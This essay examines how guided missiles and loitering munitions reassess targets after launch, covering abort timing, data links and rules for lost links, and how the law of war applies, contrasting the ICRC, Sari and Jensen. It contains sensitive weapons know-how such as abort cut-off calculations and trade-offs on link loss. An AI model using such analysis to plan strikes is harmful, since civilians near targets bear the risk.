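# Decisions after launch in autonomous missiles and drones: reassessing targets, the limits of algorithms and human responsibility

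## What can change between launch and impact

Post-launch autonomy is a weapon's capacity to choose or change what it does after launch without a further human decision. It matters when a weapon takes time to arrive. An artillery shell lands within a minute or two of firing, but a cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless aircraft, can stay in the air for an hour or more. A loitering munition (a drone with a built-in warhead) can circle an area until it finds a target or an operator gives it one. In that time, the facts behind the order to fire can change. The target may drive away, or a family may move in next door to it. The attacker may also learn from a late report that the original information was wrong, for example that a supposed barracks has been a school for years.

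Weapons that steer themselves are much older than the present debate about them. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces the American line back to the Fido, a 1943 torpedo that used underwater microphones to find and home in on German submarines. Self-steering made weapons more accurate. According to Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, half of the bombs that American crews dropped over Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the aim point, whereas guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. This accuracy helps people who live near a target, but not people who are moved to the aim point after launch.

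### The flight, phase by phase

Before launch, the crew loads the route, the target's position and the settings of the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. At launch, a booster pushes the missile away from the launcher, and a safety mechanism arms the warhead once the missile is at a safe distance.

Mid-course flight follows and takes up nearly all of a long-range missile's flight time. The missile stays on its route by measuring its own acceleration, using satellite signals or comparing the ground below with a stored map. The target is usually still far beyond the range of the missile's sensors, so they cannot detect changes there.

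Terminal guidance is the steering in the last part of the flight, often by the weapon's own sensor, which may be a radar, a heat-sensing camera or an ordinary camera. Software matches the sensor's signal against a stored picture or signature and corrects the aim before impact, when the fuze fires.

In a hypothetical case, a crew launches a missile at an enemy command post 900 km away. At 240 metres a second, roughly the speed of an airliner, the missile takes about 62 minutes to arrive. At minute 40, the enemy moves hostages into the building. The missile is then 324 km away, a little over 22 minutes from impact. If its own sensor can make out the building from 10 km away, the sensor has about 42 seconds to provide any information before impact.

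The hostages matter legally because of three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require attackers to verify targets, spare civilians as far as feasible, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

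In the command-post case, the building is still a military objective at minute 41, so distinction alone does not rule out the strike. But the expected harm to civilians has changed, so the proportionality judgement that was sound at launch now rests on a wrong estimate. Other changes affect whether the target is a military objective at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The bus looks the same in both uses, so its appearance does not show that it has stopped being a military objective.

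### What it takes to reassess a target

Target reassessment means checking after launch whether the target is still the intended one and whether the attacker may still lawfully strike it. It can change the outcome only if new information reaches the weapon or its operator, a person or program interprets that information correctly, and a different action is still possible. A weapon with a camera and a radio can easily meet some of these conditions but not others.

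Suppose the missile carries a camera, and in the last 42 seconds the image shows guards leading people through the door. The onboard software compares the building's outline with a stored one. The outlines match, and the strike goes ahead. The people were visible in the image, but no part of the system could interpret that information.

Or suppose an officer at the attacker's headquarters reads a reliable report at minute 45 and fully understands it, but the missile has no receiver. The officer then knows about the hostages for more than 17 minutes and can do nothing to help them.

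In the opposite case, the missile has a working data link (the radio or satellite connection that lets a weapon in flight send and receive information) and a tested command to turn away, but the enemy brings the hostages in a closed van and nobody reports it. The missile could be turned away throughout, but no one knows of a reason to do so.

The last of these requirements becomes especially hard to meet as the missile nears its target. If word of the hostages takes 15 minutes to get from the building to someone with the authority to act, the missile is still 108 km away, and there is probably time to send an order and change its course. If the word takes 22 minutes, the missile is 7.2 km away and 30 seconds from impact. It might still be able to turn, but it would also need somewhere harmless to come down, and a warhead that misses a command post in a city will land elsewhere in the city.

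### What the crew fixes at launch

Weapons differ in how much the crew has settled by the moment of firing, and this decides which changes can still make a difference.

The direction of the barrel and the size of the charge determine where an unguided shell lands, because the shell cannot receive information or steer after firing. Its short flight is the main protection against a change in circumstances, since not much can happen in a minute.

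A missile flown to fixed coordinates steers only to correct its own path. If the staff of a command post leave 20 minutes into an hour-long flight, the missile hits an empty building, and if hostages arrive at minute 40, it hits them, with the same precision in either case. Unless someone can send new coordinates or call off the attack through a data link, the hour of flight only increases the chance of error.

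A weapon locked on to one chosen object can respond to that object's movement. The AIM-9, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile first used in combat in 1958, follows the heat of a moving aircraft. Work uses the term "fire-and-forget" for both these weapons and those flown to a fixed aim point, because the crew has nothing further to do after picking the target. But a locked-on weapon doesn't respond to changes around its target, so a missile locked on to a lorry will follow it into a crowded market.

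When a person steers the weapon, usually by watching video from its nose, they can keep interpreting the scene until the last seconds. This arrangement has the best chance of spotting the guards at the door, but it depends on the link holding, the picture being good enough, and the operator noticing something they were not looking for.

The remaining kind of weapon searches for its target, so nobody has picked the particular object it will hit. The crew gives it an area and a target profile, which in practice is something like a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British advocacy group Article 36, defines a profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force.

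A sensible reason to build such weapons is that targets move. Work describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s, which crews were to fire along a bearing towards an enemy ship. If the missile found nothing at the end of its run, it would start a radar search of the area that the ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship making 30 knots can be anywhere within about 28 km, a circle of some 2,400 square kilometres, and doubling the time quadruples the area. A larger area is more likely to contain another vessel with a similar radar return.

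The same worry stopped a later American project, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could fly out 70 miles (about 113 km) and search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers that matched its library of signatures. It did well in tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders judged that searching a larger area for longer raised the risk of striking the wrong target. He adds that a data link would have reduced this risk, but it would have cost more and introduced new vulnerabilities.

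### Which of these count as autonomous weapons

Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and engage them (apply force to them) "without further intervention by an operator". This includes supervised weapons, such as air-defence systems in automatic mode, which operators can override but which can fire without any action from them. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An earlier version of the directive, reproduced in the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), said "human operator" in both definitions. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that the current directive, which drops "human", defines an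 operator as a person.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, as weapon systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. It adds that once a person activates the system, a signal from the surroundings that matches a generalised target profile triggers the force. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

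The third definition comes from the group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. The group's September 2026 report, quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), describes lethal autonomous weapon systems as able, with no intervention by the person operating them, to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes "loss of life". The text is not binding, and in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026).

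The missile in the command-post case normally falls outside all of these definitions. It may fly for an hour with no human able to intervene, but a person chose the building, and the definitions depend on who picks the particular target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) accordingly lists certain fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, and the ICRC holds that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The chair of the UN group drew a similar line, telling delegates, according to an automatic UN transcript, that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people behind the attack, such as a particular formation. If people supply only a category and the system selects which objects within it to strike, the system still meets the definition.

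The three definitions differ slightly on borderline cases. The CBU-105 is an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. According to Work, the Pentagon treats such weapons as semi-autonomous because a human chose the group. The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions, the class that includes these, among the weapons that already meet its definition of autonomous. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons also depends on what a weapon is intended to engage, while the UN chair insisted that the group's text depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended. This makes it hard to classify a missile that can search by itself but that a crew sends at one ship they have identified. The American wording leaves room to call it semi-autonomous, but its ability to search would seem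 to count against that under the UN text.

The word "select" is part of the trouble because, as Sari observes, a person usually chooses the category of target and the machine finds a member of it. If both steps count as selection, no such weapon selects entirely by itself, but counting only the machine's step leaves a large human contribution out of the definition. Sari would emphasise the division of labour between operator and system, which is probably more useful for understanding reassessment.

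Lundgren and Wood argue that the usual definition is too broad for most purposes because it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar emissions and even landmines. They say the UN group's wording about loss of life does not narrow it much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. Stricter definitions have also had problems. The British defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

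The label "autonomous weapon" is a poor guide to what a weapon can do about hostages 40 minutes after launch. The standard definition is broad enough to include landmines, which cannot reassess anything. Yet it excludes a missile sent at a building that a person chose, even if the missile's software could break off the attack without human approval. That ability would be an important kind of autonomy after launch.

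Software that only advises commanders falls outside the definitions because it applies no force. Such decision-support systems sift intelligence, propose targets or estimate civilian harm, and a person then decides. Sari distinguishes them from autonomous weapons on this basis, noting that the legal rules on weapons apply to autonomous weapons because they engage targets directly. The ICRC leaves advisory tools out of its analysis. A program at headquarters would be decision support whether it flagged the report about the hostages at minute 41 or ranked it as unreliable and put it at the bottom of the officer's list.

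## How a weapon or its operator reassesses a target in flight

Reassessment in flight is a loop. A sensor picks up a signal, such as a radar echo or a video picture. Software or a person compares it with a description of the target, estimates how well they match, and lets the attack continue or aborts it. An abort can mean diverting, disarming or destroying the weapon, or delaying the attack until more information is available. The loop repeats many times a second in software, but much more slowly when a person is watching a screen.

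The confidence estimate is easy to misread. Recognition software typically scores each object's resemblance to the target profile and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold set by its designers. Suppose that, in tests, a program accepted 95 of every 100 missile launchers but also 2 of every 100 lorries. At those rates, in an area with one launcher and 50 lorries, it would accept an average of 0.95 launchers and one lorry, so a match is slightly more likely to be a lorry. With a higher threshold, the program would accept fewer lorries but miss more launchers.

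American weapons that search for their own targets have a library of approved targets, and according to Work, they do not attack anything missing from it. This protects objects that look different from the target, but not people standing next to an object that matches.

### When the weapon decides on board

The Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can find a target, attack it and break off the attack without an operator. Watts and Bode (2023) describe how it works in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, relying largely on the maker's own material. Before launch, the crew chooses an area and the radio frequencies to look for. The drone has a range of 200 km and can stay up for nine hours. It flies to the area and circles while its receiver searches for enemy radars. If a signal matches, the drone homes in on the source. If the radar switches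 off during the attack, the drone breaks off and goes back to circling.

This counts as reassessment because new information after launch changes what the weapon does, but the radio signal is the only information the Harpy uses. It breaks off when the signal stops, even though a silent radar is usually still a military objective. This may sometimes save civilians who happen to be nearby, but if guards lead hostages past a radar that keeps transmitting, the attack continues.

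Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which closely resembles the Harpy, reportedly breaks off an attack in the same way. Officials at the institute that develops it say it can fly more than 500 km after losing a radar's signal, in case the radar comes back on. Waiting that long avoids a blind strike but also gives civilians more time to move into the area.

### When an operator decides over a data link

IAI's Harop looks similar but carries cameras and a two-way data link. It flies by itself to a holding area. An operator then sends it towards the target area, studies the video and picks a target, which the drone tracks and dives at. IAI advertises a "wave-off" function, which lets the operator call off the attack.

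The operator goes through the same loop as the software but can compare the picture with everything they know. They might notice a school bus that nobody told them to look for. Still, video often leaves out the most important fact, such as who is inside a vehicle, and that information usually has to come from another source. According to an Armenian defence ministry spokesman, an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus in 2016 and killed seven military volunteers.

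IAI's smaller Mini Harpy combines the two approaches. Its radio receiver finds a possible target, and its camera then lets the operator look at it before approving the strike. It can also attack transmitting radars without an operator, so a person may check the target on some missions but not others.

The person who reassesses a cruise missile's target may be hundreds of kilometres away. According to *Tomahawk* (2025), a fact sheet from NAVAIR, the US Navy's air systems command, crews can redirect the American Tomahawk Block IV, which entered service in 2004, by satellite to any of 15 stored alternative targets or to new GPS coordinates. The missile can also loiter over an area and send back pictures of bomb damage. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says it can loiter for hours. The newer Block V can also receive new targets in flight.

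NAVAIR describes a missile that people can redirect, not one that judges the target for itself. In the command-post case, the officer who reads about the hostages at minute 45 could use such a link to make the missile circle while staff check the report. Ten minutes of circling would use as much fuel as flying 144 km, so the crew would need to have planned for it.

The officer could also send the missile to one of its stored alternatives. But those were also last checked before launch, so after 45 minutes the information about them is as old as the information about the command post. Redirecting a missile in effect starts a new attack, so the new target needs its own check.

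### When a missile finds its ship on arrival

Anti-ship missiles have to reassess their targets in flight because ships move. Lockheed Martin says that its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), a current American example, can pick out a specific ship within a group using its own sensors, and that it relies less than older missiles on satellite navigation and data links.

This claim is about whether the missile has found the ship the crew intended to hit. A missile could identify the right frigate and still hit it while a fishing boat is alongside. To spare the fishing boat, the software would have to check for other vessels near the target and have a rule for what to do about them.

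American policy leaves much of this to planning. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current edition of Directive 3000.09, covers missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. It treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the sensor switches on. The crew must therefore predict where other ships will be, since a ferry well outside the area at launch may be in view when the missile arrives.

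Combat experience with the older Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile is no help here. Work notes that it never saw combat before it left service.

### AI terminal guidance in Ukraine and Russia

The pilot of a small attack drone often loses the video in the last seconds because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind trees or buildings. Ukrainian and Russian developers have responded with software that takes over the final approach. In the basic version, the pilot finds a target on the screen and marks it. The software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

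Here a person has chosen the target, and the software only locates it in the image. The software may also detect that it has lost the target, but it doesn't check whether the target is still lawful. If a child runs up to the marked lorry, the pilot can react only while the link works, and the software is meant for when the link fails.

The public evidence is much weaker for weapons that find and choose targets by themselves. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) studied the use of loitering munitions in Ukraine, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. Among 24 of these weapons, they found references to AI for only two, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. Most makers say that an operator has to authorise each strike and can call it off. In their catalogue, Bode and Watts caution that they did not watch the weapons in tests and do not know whether armies use all the advertised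 functions.

The Kargu-2 shows why makers' descriptions should be read with caution. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya appeared to describe it as an autonomous weapon that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used a year earlier. Its maker, STM, replied that the operator fully performs its missions. But STM had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", as Bode and Watts point out in an article for an ICRC blog. A company may play up autonomy to attract buyers and play it down after bad publicity, so neither of STM's descriptions is enough to establish what happened in Libya.

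The chief executive of AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade drones, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". This is a claim about what the company could build, not about what soldiers are using.

The catalogue's sources date from January 2023 or earlier, and drone software in Ukraine and Russia has developed quickly since, so two out of 24 is probably an underestimate for today's weapons. Footage of strikes is weak evidence of who chose the target, because a box around a tank looks the same whether the pilot or the software put it there. Steering towards a target that a pilot has marked is a modest and believable function, but claims that a drone chose its own target need better evidence, such as test records or logs of when the pilot last had control.

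### The last useful moment to abort

An abort order has to arrive while the weapon can still act on it. Suppose an operator needs 12 seconds to notice people in the picture, decide to abort and get the order to the missile. At 240 metres a second, the missile travels 2,880 metres in that time, or about 2.9 km. If the people first come into view when the missile is closer to them than this, the order will arrive too late.

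The missile also needs room to turn. If it can turn at twice the acceleration of gravity (an assumed figure), its path follows a circle with a radius of 240² ÷ 19.6, or about 2.9 km. To pass 500 metres to one side of the building, it must start turning about 1.6 km before reaching it. Adding this to the 2.9 km gives a cut-off of about 4.5 km, or 19 seconds before impact. In the command-post case, the camera can resolve the building for the last 42 seconds, but the operator can use only the first 23 of those.

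If onboard software instead takes one second to detect a change and decide, the cut-off falls to about 1.9 km, or 8 seconds before impact. The missile still needs the same room to turn, but new information can affect the outcome for 11 seconds longer. This is an advantage of deciding on board, provided that the software can recognise hostages.

Slower weapons give operators more time to reassess a target. A drone diving at 60 metres a second travels only 180 metres in the three seconds an operator with live video takes to react. IAI says that the Mini Harpy gives operators control "up to the last moment", which is roughly plausible for a slow drone with a good link but would be quite misleading for a cruise missile.

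With some weapons, the last useful moment to reassess a target comes before the final stage begins. Work cites the CBU-105, whose 40 small munitions strike within seconds of their release. He calculates that supervising them individually would take 40 operators, and concludes that requiring a person to be able to stop every step of every attack would be impractical. That seems right for those few seconds, but the argument is much weaker for a cruise missile that flies for an hour, because one person could watch for new reports and still have time to act on them.

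### What happens when the link fails

A weapon that depends on an operator needs a rule for what to do if it loses contact. It might continue to its last approved target, abort at once, or, if it has enough fuel, circle and wait for the link to return. Somebody has to choose the rule before launch, because no one can send a new instruction once the link is down.

Whether a missile should abort when it loses contact depends on how often links fail and how often the facts change. Suppose 40 of 100 missiles lose contact, and in 1% of those 40 flights something happens afterwards that would have led the commander to stop the attack. A rule to abort would give up 40 attacks to prevent an average of 0.4 wrongful ones, or 100 missiles lost for each wrongful strike prevented. At NAVAIR's figure of about $3.64 million for a Block V Tomahawk, those 100 missiles alone would cost about $364 million.

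These numbers help explain why commanders might prefer to continue, but the numbers vary a lot by target. If the chance of a disqualifying change is 10%, as it might be for a building on a busy street, the number of missiles aborted for each wrongful strike prevented falls to ten. The army can also usually repeat an attack it has called off, whereas the deaths of hostages are irreversible. It therefore makes sense to set the rule for each mission and to favour aborting more strongly when civilians are likely to be nearby.

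American policy has addressed only part of this. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive said that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not, if they lost contact, select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. They could still strike a target the operator had chosen earlier, so the rule would not have helped the hostages in the command post. The 2023 edition omits the sentence on lost contact, but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons still limits them to targets an operator has selected.

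The 2023 edition also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intends. If they can't, they must end the attack or get further input from an operator, and without a link they can only end it. But a missile that is on course and on time may be within all the limits its software can check, even though the building is now full of hostages.

If a weapon aborts whenever it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can stop attacks by jamming communications. If it continues, it cannot use anything the operator learns after contact is lost. Moving more of the decision on board avoids both problems in theory, because the weapon can keep checking its target without contact. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" as American forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without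 reliable communications.

Official plans are moving in the same direction. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. According to the new text, there will be AI systems that start actions while people monitor them, and the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". In June, Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* on a presidential order to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the doctrine may go beyond current practice.

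Human monitoring also needs a communications link, though. If jamming is the reason for moving decisions on board, the person monitoring the weapon will often lose contact at the same moment that an operator controlling it would have.

### Where an aborted weapon comes down

A cruise missile that turns away still has its warhead and some fuel when it comes down. Stopping the warhead from exploding reduces the damage but doesn't prevent all of it. A Tomahawk weighs about 1,500 kg at launch, including its booster. One tonne of missile hitting a building at 240 metres a second has about 29 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy in 7 kg of TNT. Leftover fuel could start a fire, and an unexploded warhead is a danger to whoever finds it.

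Watts and Bode report that crews can program the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, to either attack a second target or ditch in a preselected area if it can't find its first target. These options pose very different risks to civilians. Even the ditching area is safe only if it is still empty when the drone arrives, so open sea is a better choice than farmland.

Finding such a place is harder in a city. Bode and Watts found that makers advertise 18 of the 24 loitering munitions in their study for use in populated areas. A small drone with a small warhead may be able to reach a park or a river, but a large missile has fewer options.

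Aborting early helps a great deal because the missile can still reach more places. Suppose the missile in the command-post case has just enough fuel to reach its target. At 108 km from the target, it can reach any point within a circle of about 36,600 square kilometres, ignoring the room it needs to turn. At 7.2 km, the circle is about 160 square kilometres, and most of that may be city.

An operator who gets the report of hostages at minute 45 can probably find an empty field to divert the weapon to. If the operator first sees the hostages on video in the final half-minute, they may have to choose between the people in the building and the residents of the surrounding streets, with only a few seconds to work out how many of them there are.

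## What the law requires once a weapon is in flight

The main legal rules on calling off a strike are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article lists the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. It does not mention software or guided missiles, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to take these precautions ends at launch or continues until the weapon strikes.

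The Protocol binds the states that have joined it, which include Britain, Germany and Italy but not the United States or Israel. But most of its rules on attacks reflect customary law, as Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop*. Customary law comes from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty. An ICRC study of customary law includes all the precautions described below. The study is not binding, so a state outside the treaty has more room to argue about the wording of a duty, but it could not plausibly claim to have no such duties.

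### The duties in Article 57

Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Such operations include more than attacks, which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A drone on its way to a search area is part of a military operation even if its attack has not yet begun. The duty requires more care when the risk to civilians is greater, according to *Scenario 27* of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, a collection of worked legal examples hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre.

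Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must make every feasible effort to check that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry this duty. Sari reports that most states now take a broader view. Under the British military manual, even a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative is responsible, provided they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. An operator who can wave off a drone has this kind of discretion.

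The duty to verify a target continues after it is put on an approved list. The British manual tells staff to keep reviewing their lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has deployed elsewhere. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting information up to launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

Other parts of Article 57 require attackers to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, to refrain from disproportionate attacks and to warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

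Article 57(2)(b) is the rule that applies most directly to a weapon in flight. Under it, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The last condition is the relevant one in the command-post case, so someone has to weigh the hostages' likely deaths against the value of destroying the command post.

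Many of these duties require only what is "feasible", which states have defined as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. Military considerations include competing demands on reconnaissance aircraft and the danger to troops who would have to collect more information. An earlier draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, but Britain objected that this was unrealistic. An attacker can therefore make a proper effort to verify a target, hit the wrong building and still have complied with the duty.

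However, an honest mistake does not always excuse an attack. In one of the toolkit's examples, a state relies on poor intelligence and aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood, although it has sensors that could have identified the target precisely. Under the toolkit's analysis, the state has not done everything feasible, even if the attackers sincerely believed the target was military.

States also differ on how sure an attacker must be. Sari reports that Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. The recognition program described earlier accepted an average of 0.95 missile launchers and one lorry. About 49% of the targets it accepted would therefore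 be launchers, which is just below Norway's threshold and far below reasonable certainty.

Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. This is sensible, but a program with a fixed threshold can't apply it unless someone resets the threshold for each mission.

### Can the attacker finish assessing before launch?

In a position paper published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, the ICRC argues that users of an autonomous weapon have to assess its attacks when they activate it. Its premise is that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Because autonomous weapons by definition need no human intervention after activation, the ICRC concludes that people can make the necessary judgements only beforehand. In its view, each attack therefore begins at activation, even if the weapon finds its target hours later. It compares this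 with the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

The user must consider every strike the weapon could make anywhere in its area while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. A crew launching a Harpy that circles for nine hours would have to be satisfied that they could lawfully attack any radar that might trigger it during that time. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only with strict limits on the targets, the area and the duration.

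The argument gives a good reason to make a full assessment before activation, but it doesn't show that a later one is impossible. A weapon that needs no human intervention may still allow it, and the ICRC itself notes that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time. An operator who can watch and intervene can continue to assess the attack after activation.

Other lawyers think an attack begins when the weapon selects a target or applies force against it. On that view, a Harpy could circle for hours before there was any attack to cancel, and until then the duty of constant care would be civilians' main protection. The command-post case is simpler because the crew aims at a particular building. The toolkit treats such a launch as an attack whether or not the missile arrives, so the duty to cancel applies throughout the 62 minutes.

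### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari argues that nobody can fully verify a target before it exists as a particular object. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the facts make the target a military objective ("legal characterisation"), and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one those findings concern ("individuation").

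A crew may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. Sari points out that Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which suggests particular objects rather than categories. Courts have read the law similarly. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges did not accept that the general character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and looked at who was targeted in each incident.

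If this is right, a crew that sends a weapon to search for its own target can't finish verifying the target when it activates the weapon. The crew also can't finish assessing proportionality then, because the expected harm depends on where the target is and who is nearby.

The ICRC could reply that a crew can sometimes rule out every unlawful target in advance. If the only vessels in a stretch of sea were enemy warships, the weapon would have little left to confirm. This narrows the practical disagreement considerably, but Sari is still right that something remains to be checked after launch, because there may be other vessels the crew didn't know about.

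Sari also challenges the ICRC's claim that only people may make legal determinations. If verification includes such a determination, and part of verification can happen only after the weapon has found a target, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not draw that conclusion. It could reply that matching an object to a profile is a technical task, which it allows machines to perform. That answer works fairly well for an enemy radar signal but badly for a hotel that houses troops for a night, because whether the hotel is a target depends on facts that its appearance does not reveal.

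### Two model weapons

Sari describes two model configurations to show how people and machines might share the work. The first is based on the Harpy drone. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, build the library of signals and set the required level of certainty. The drone then gathers some of the information, judges how well a signal matches the library and confirms the individual target.

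Sari thinks the machine's share is modest, because the drone recognises the target by a hostile radar signal, the same feature that defines the target category. He adds that the drone strikes as soon as it has confirmed the target, so it does not have to keep checking it. This second point is less convincing, because the dive takes time and the drone breaks off the attack if the signal stops.

The second configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that uses AI to recognise targets in camera images. Normally, an operator assigns a specific target to each weapon. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery in unknown positions. It classifies what it finds, ranks the possible targets and divides the attack among them.

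This version performs more of the verification. It uses learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant facts, so its reliability depends on how closely the features match the facts. It must also track each target from detection to strike. If it could adjust its own profiles or thresholds, it would begin to change the legal category that people had approved.

Both models leave open the question of harm to people near the target. Sari says an attacker could send sensor information back to a human, have the machine make the assessment, or program the weapon to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians. He thinks current AI lacks the judgement to make the assessment, and that disengaging at every detected risk would severely limit a weapon's usefulness.

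The Harpy can do none of these things because it senses only radio signals. A crew could use it responsibly only where they had good reason to expect no civilians near any possible target. On proportionality, Sari's analysis therefore leads to the kind of advance assessment that the ICRC wants, at least for simple weapons.

### Does the law require a human decision?

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require human judgement, and that future weapons may carry out the analysis as well as people or better. He also notes that states have not agreed on any requirement for human involvement in selecting and engaging targets.

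This lack of agreement is good evidence that states have not accepted a separate rule requiring a human decision, but it does not settle what the existing text means. The ICRC's strongest textual evidence is the phrase "those who plan or decide", which seems to refer to people. Sari answers that the duty can fall on people without dictating what tools they use to fulfil it. He adds that the equally authentic French text uses wording that is not limited to natural persons.

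Another objection is that an attacker must, in case of doubt, presume that a person or a normally civilian object is civilian, and doubt seems to be a human state of mind. Sari replies that software can apply the presumption by holding fire when its confidence score is too low. That is reasonable if the score measures the right thing, but a program may identify the right building with high confidence and have no information about who is inside.

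Sari would allow full delegation to a machine only if it were good enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. If people could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible would require their involvement, other things being equal. This position is more persuasive than treating human judgement as either always compulsory or legally irrelevant, although it gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides whether the machine is good enough.

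### The command post under the three readings

The ICRC's paper does not directly cover the command-post missile, because a person chose the building. If the crew applied the paper's approach, then before launch they would consider what might reasonably change over the next 62 minutes. If the enemy had repeatedly moved prisoners into its headquarters, the arrival of hostages would be foreseeable. If nothing suggested that hostages might arrive, the crew's assessment at launch could be sound. The officer who learned of the hostages at minute 45 would still have to reconsider the attack.

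On Sari's analysis, the crew must verify the building before launch and can also assess proportionality at that point, because they know the target. The duty to verify continues until the strike. For this missile, he and the ICRC would therefore ask for much the same thing.

The ICRC and Sari disagree if the crew instead sends the missile to find a mobile command vehicle somewhere in a district. The ICRC would require the crew to be satisfied before launch that every possible strike would be lawful. Sari would let the missile confirm the individual vehicle, provided its software was reliable enough. Someone or something would then have to assess the danger to people nearby, such as those on a school bus beside the vehicle, because recognising the target meets only part of the duty.

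Jensen's reading would allow software to do the whole analysis. In the original case, the software would have to recognise the hostages during the last 42 seconds, estimate how many might die and weigh those deaths against the value of the command post. A missile that only matches the building's outline does none of this. Even the most permissive reading therefore requires the attacker to ensure that the analysis is done.

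### To whom must it become apparent?

The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify to whom an attack's unlawfulness must become apparent. Sari reports that the commentary on a 1973 draft dealt separately with those who launch an attack, because earlier observations might prove wrong and circumstances might change. This suggests that the drafters expected someone to be in a position to notice such errors or changes, but nobody is in that position when a missile has no camera or receiver.

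On the narrowest reading, the duty to cancel an attack arises only when its unlawfulness is apparent to a person who can stop it. Attackers could then avoid the duty by not watching, but Article 57's other duties largely remove that advantage. Attackers must take constant care and make all feasible efforts to verify the target, so failing to watch may itself be a breach.

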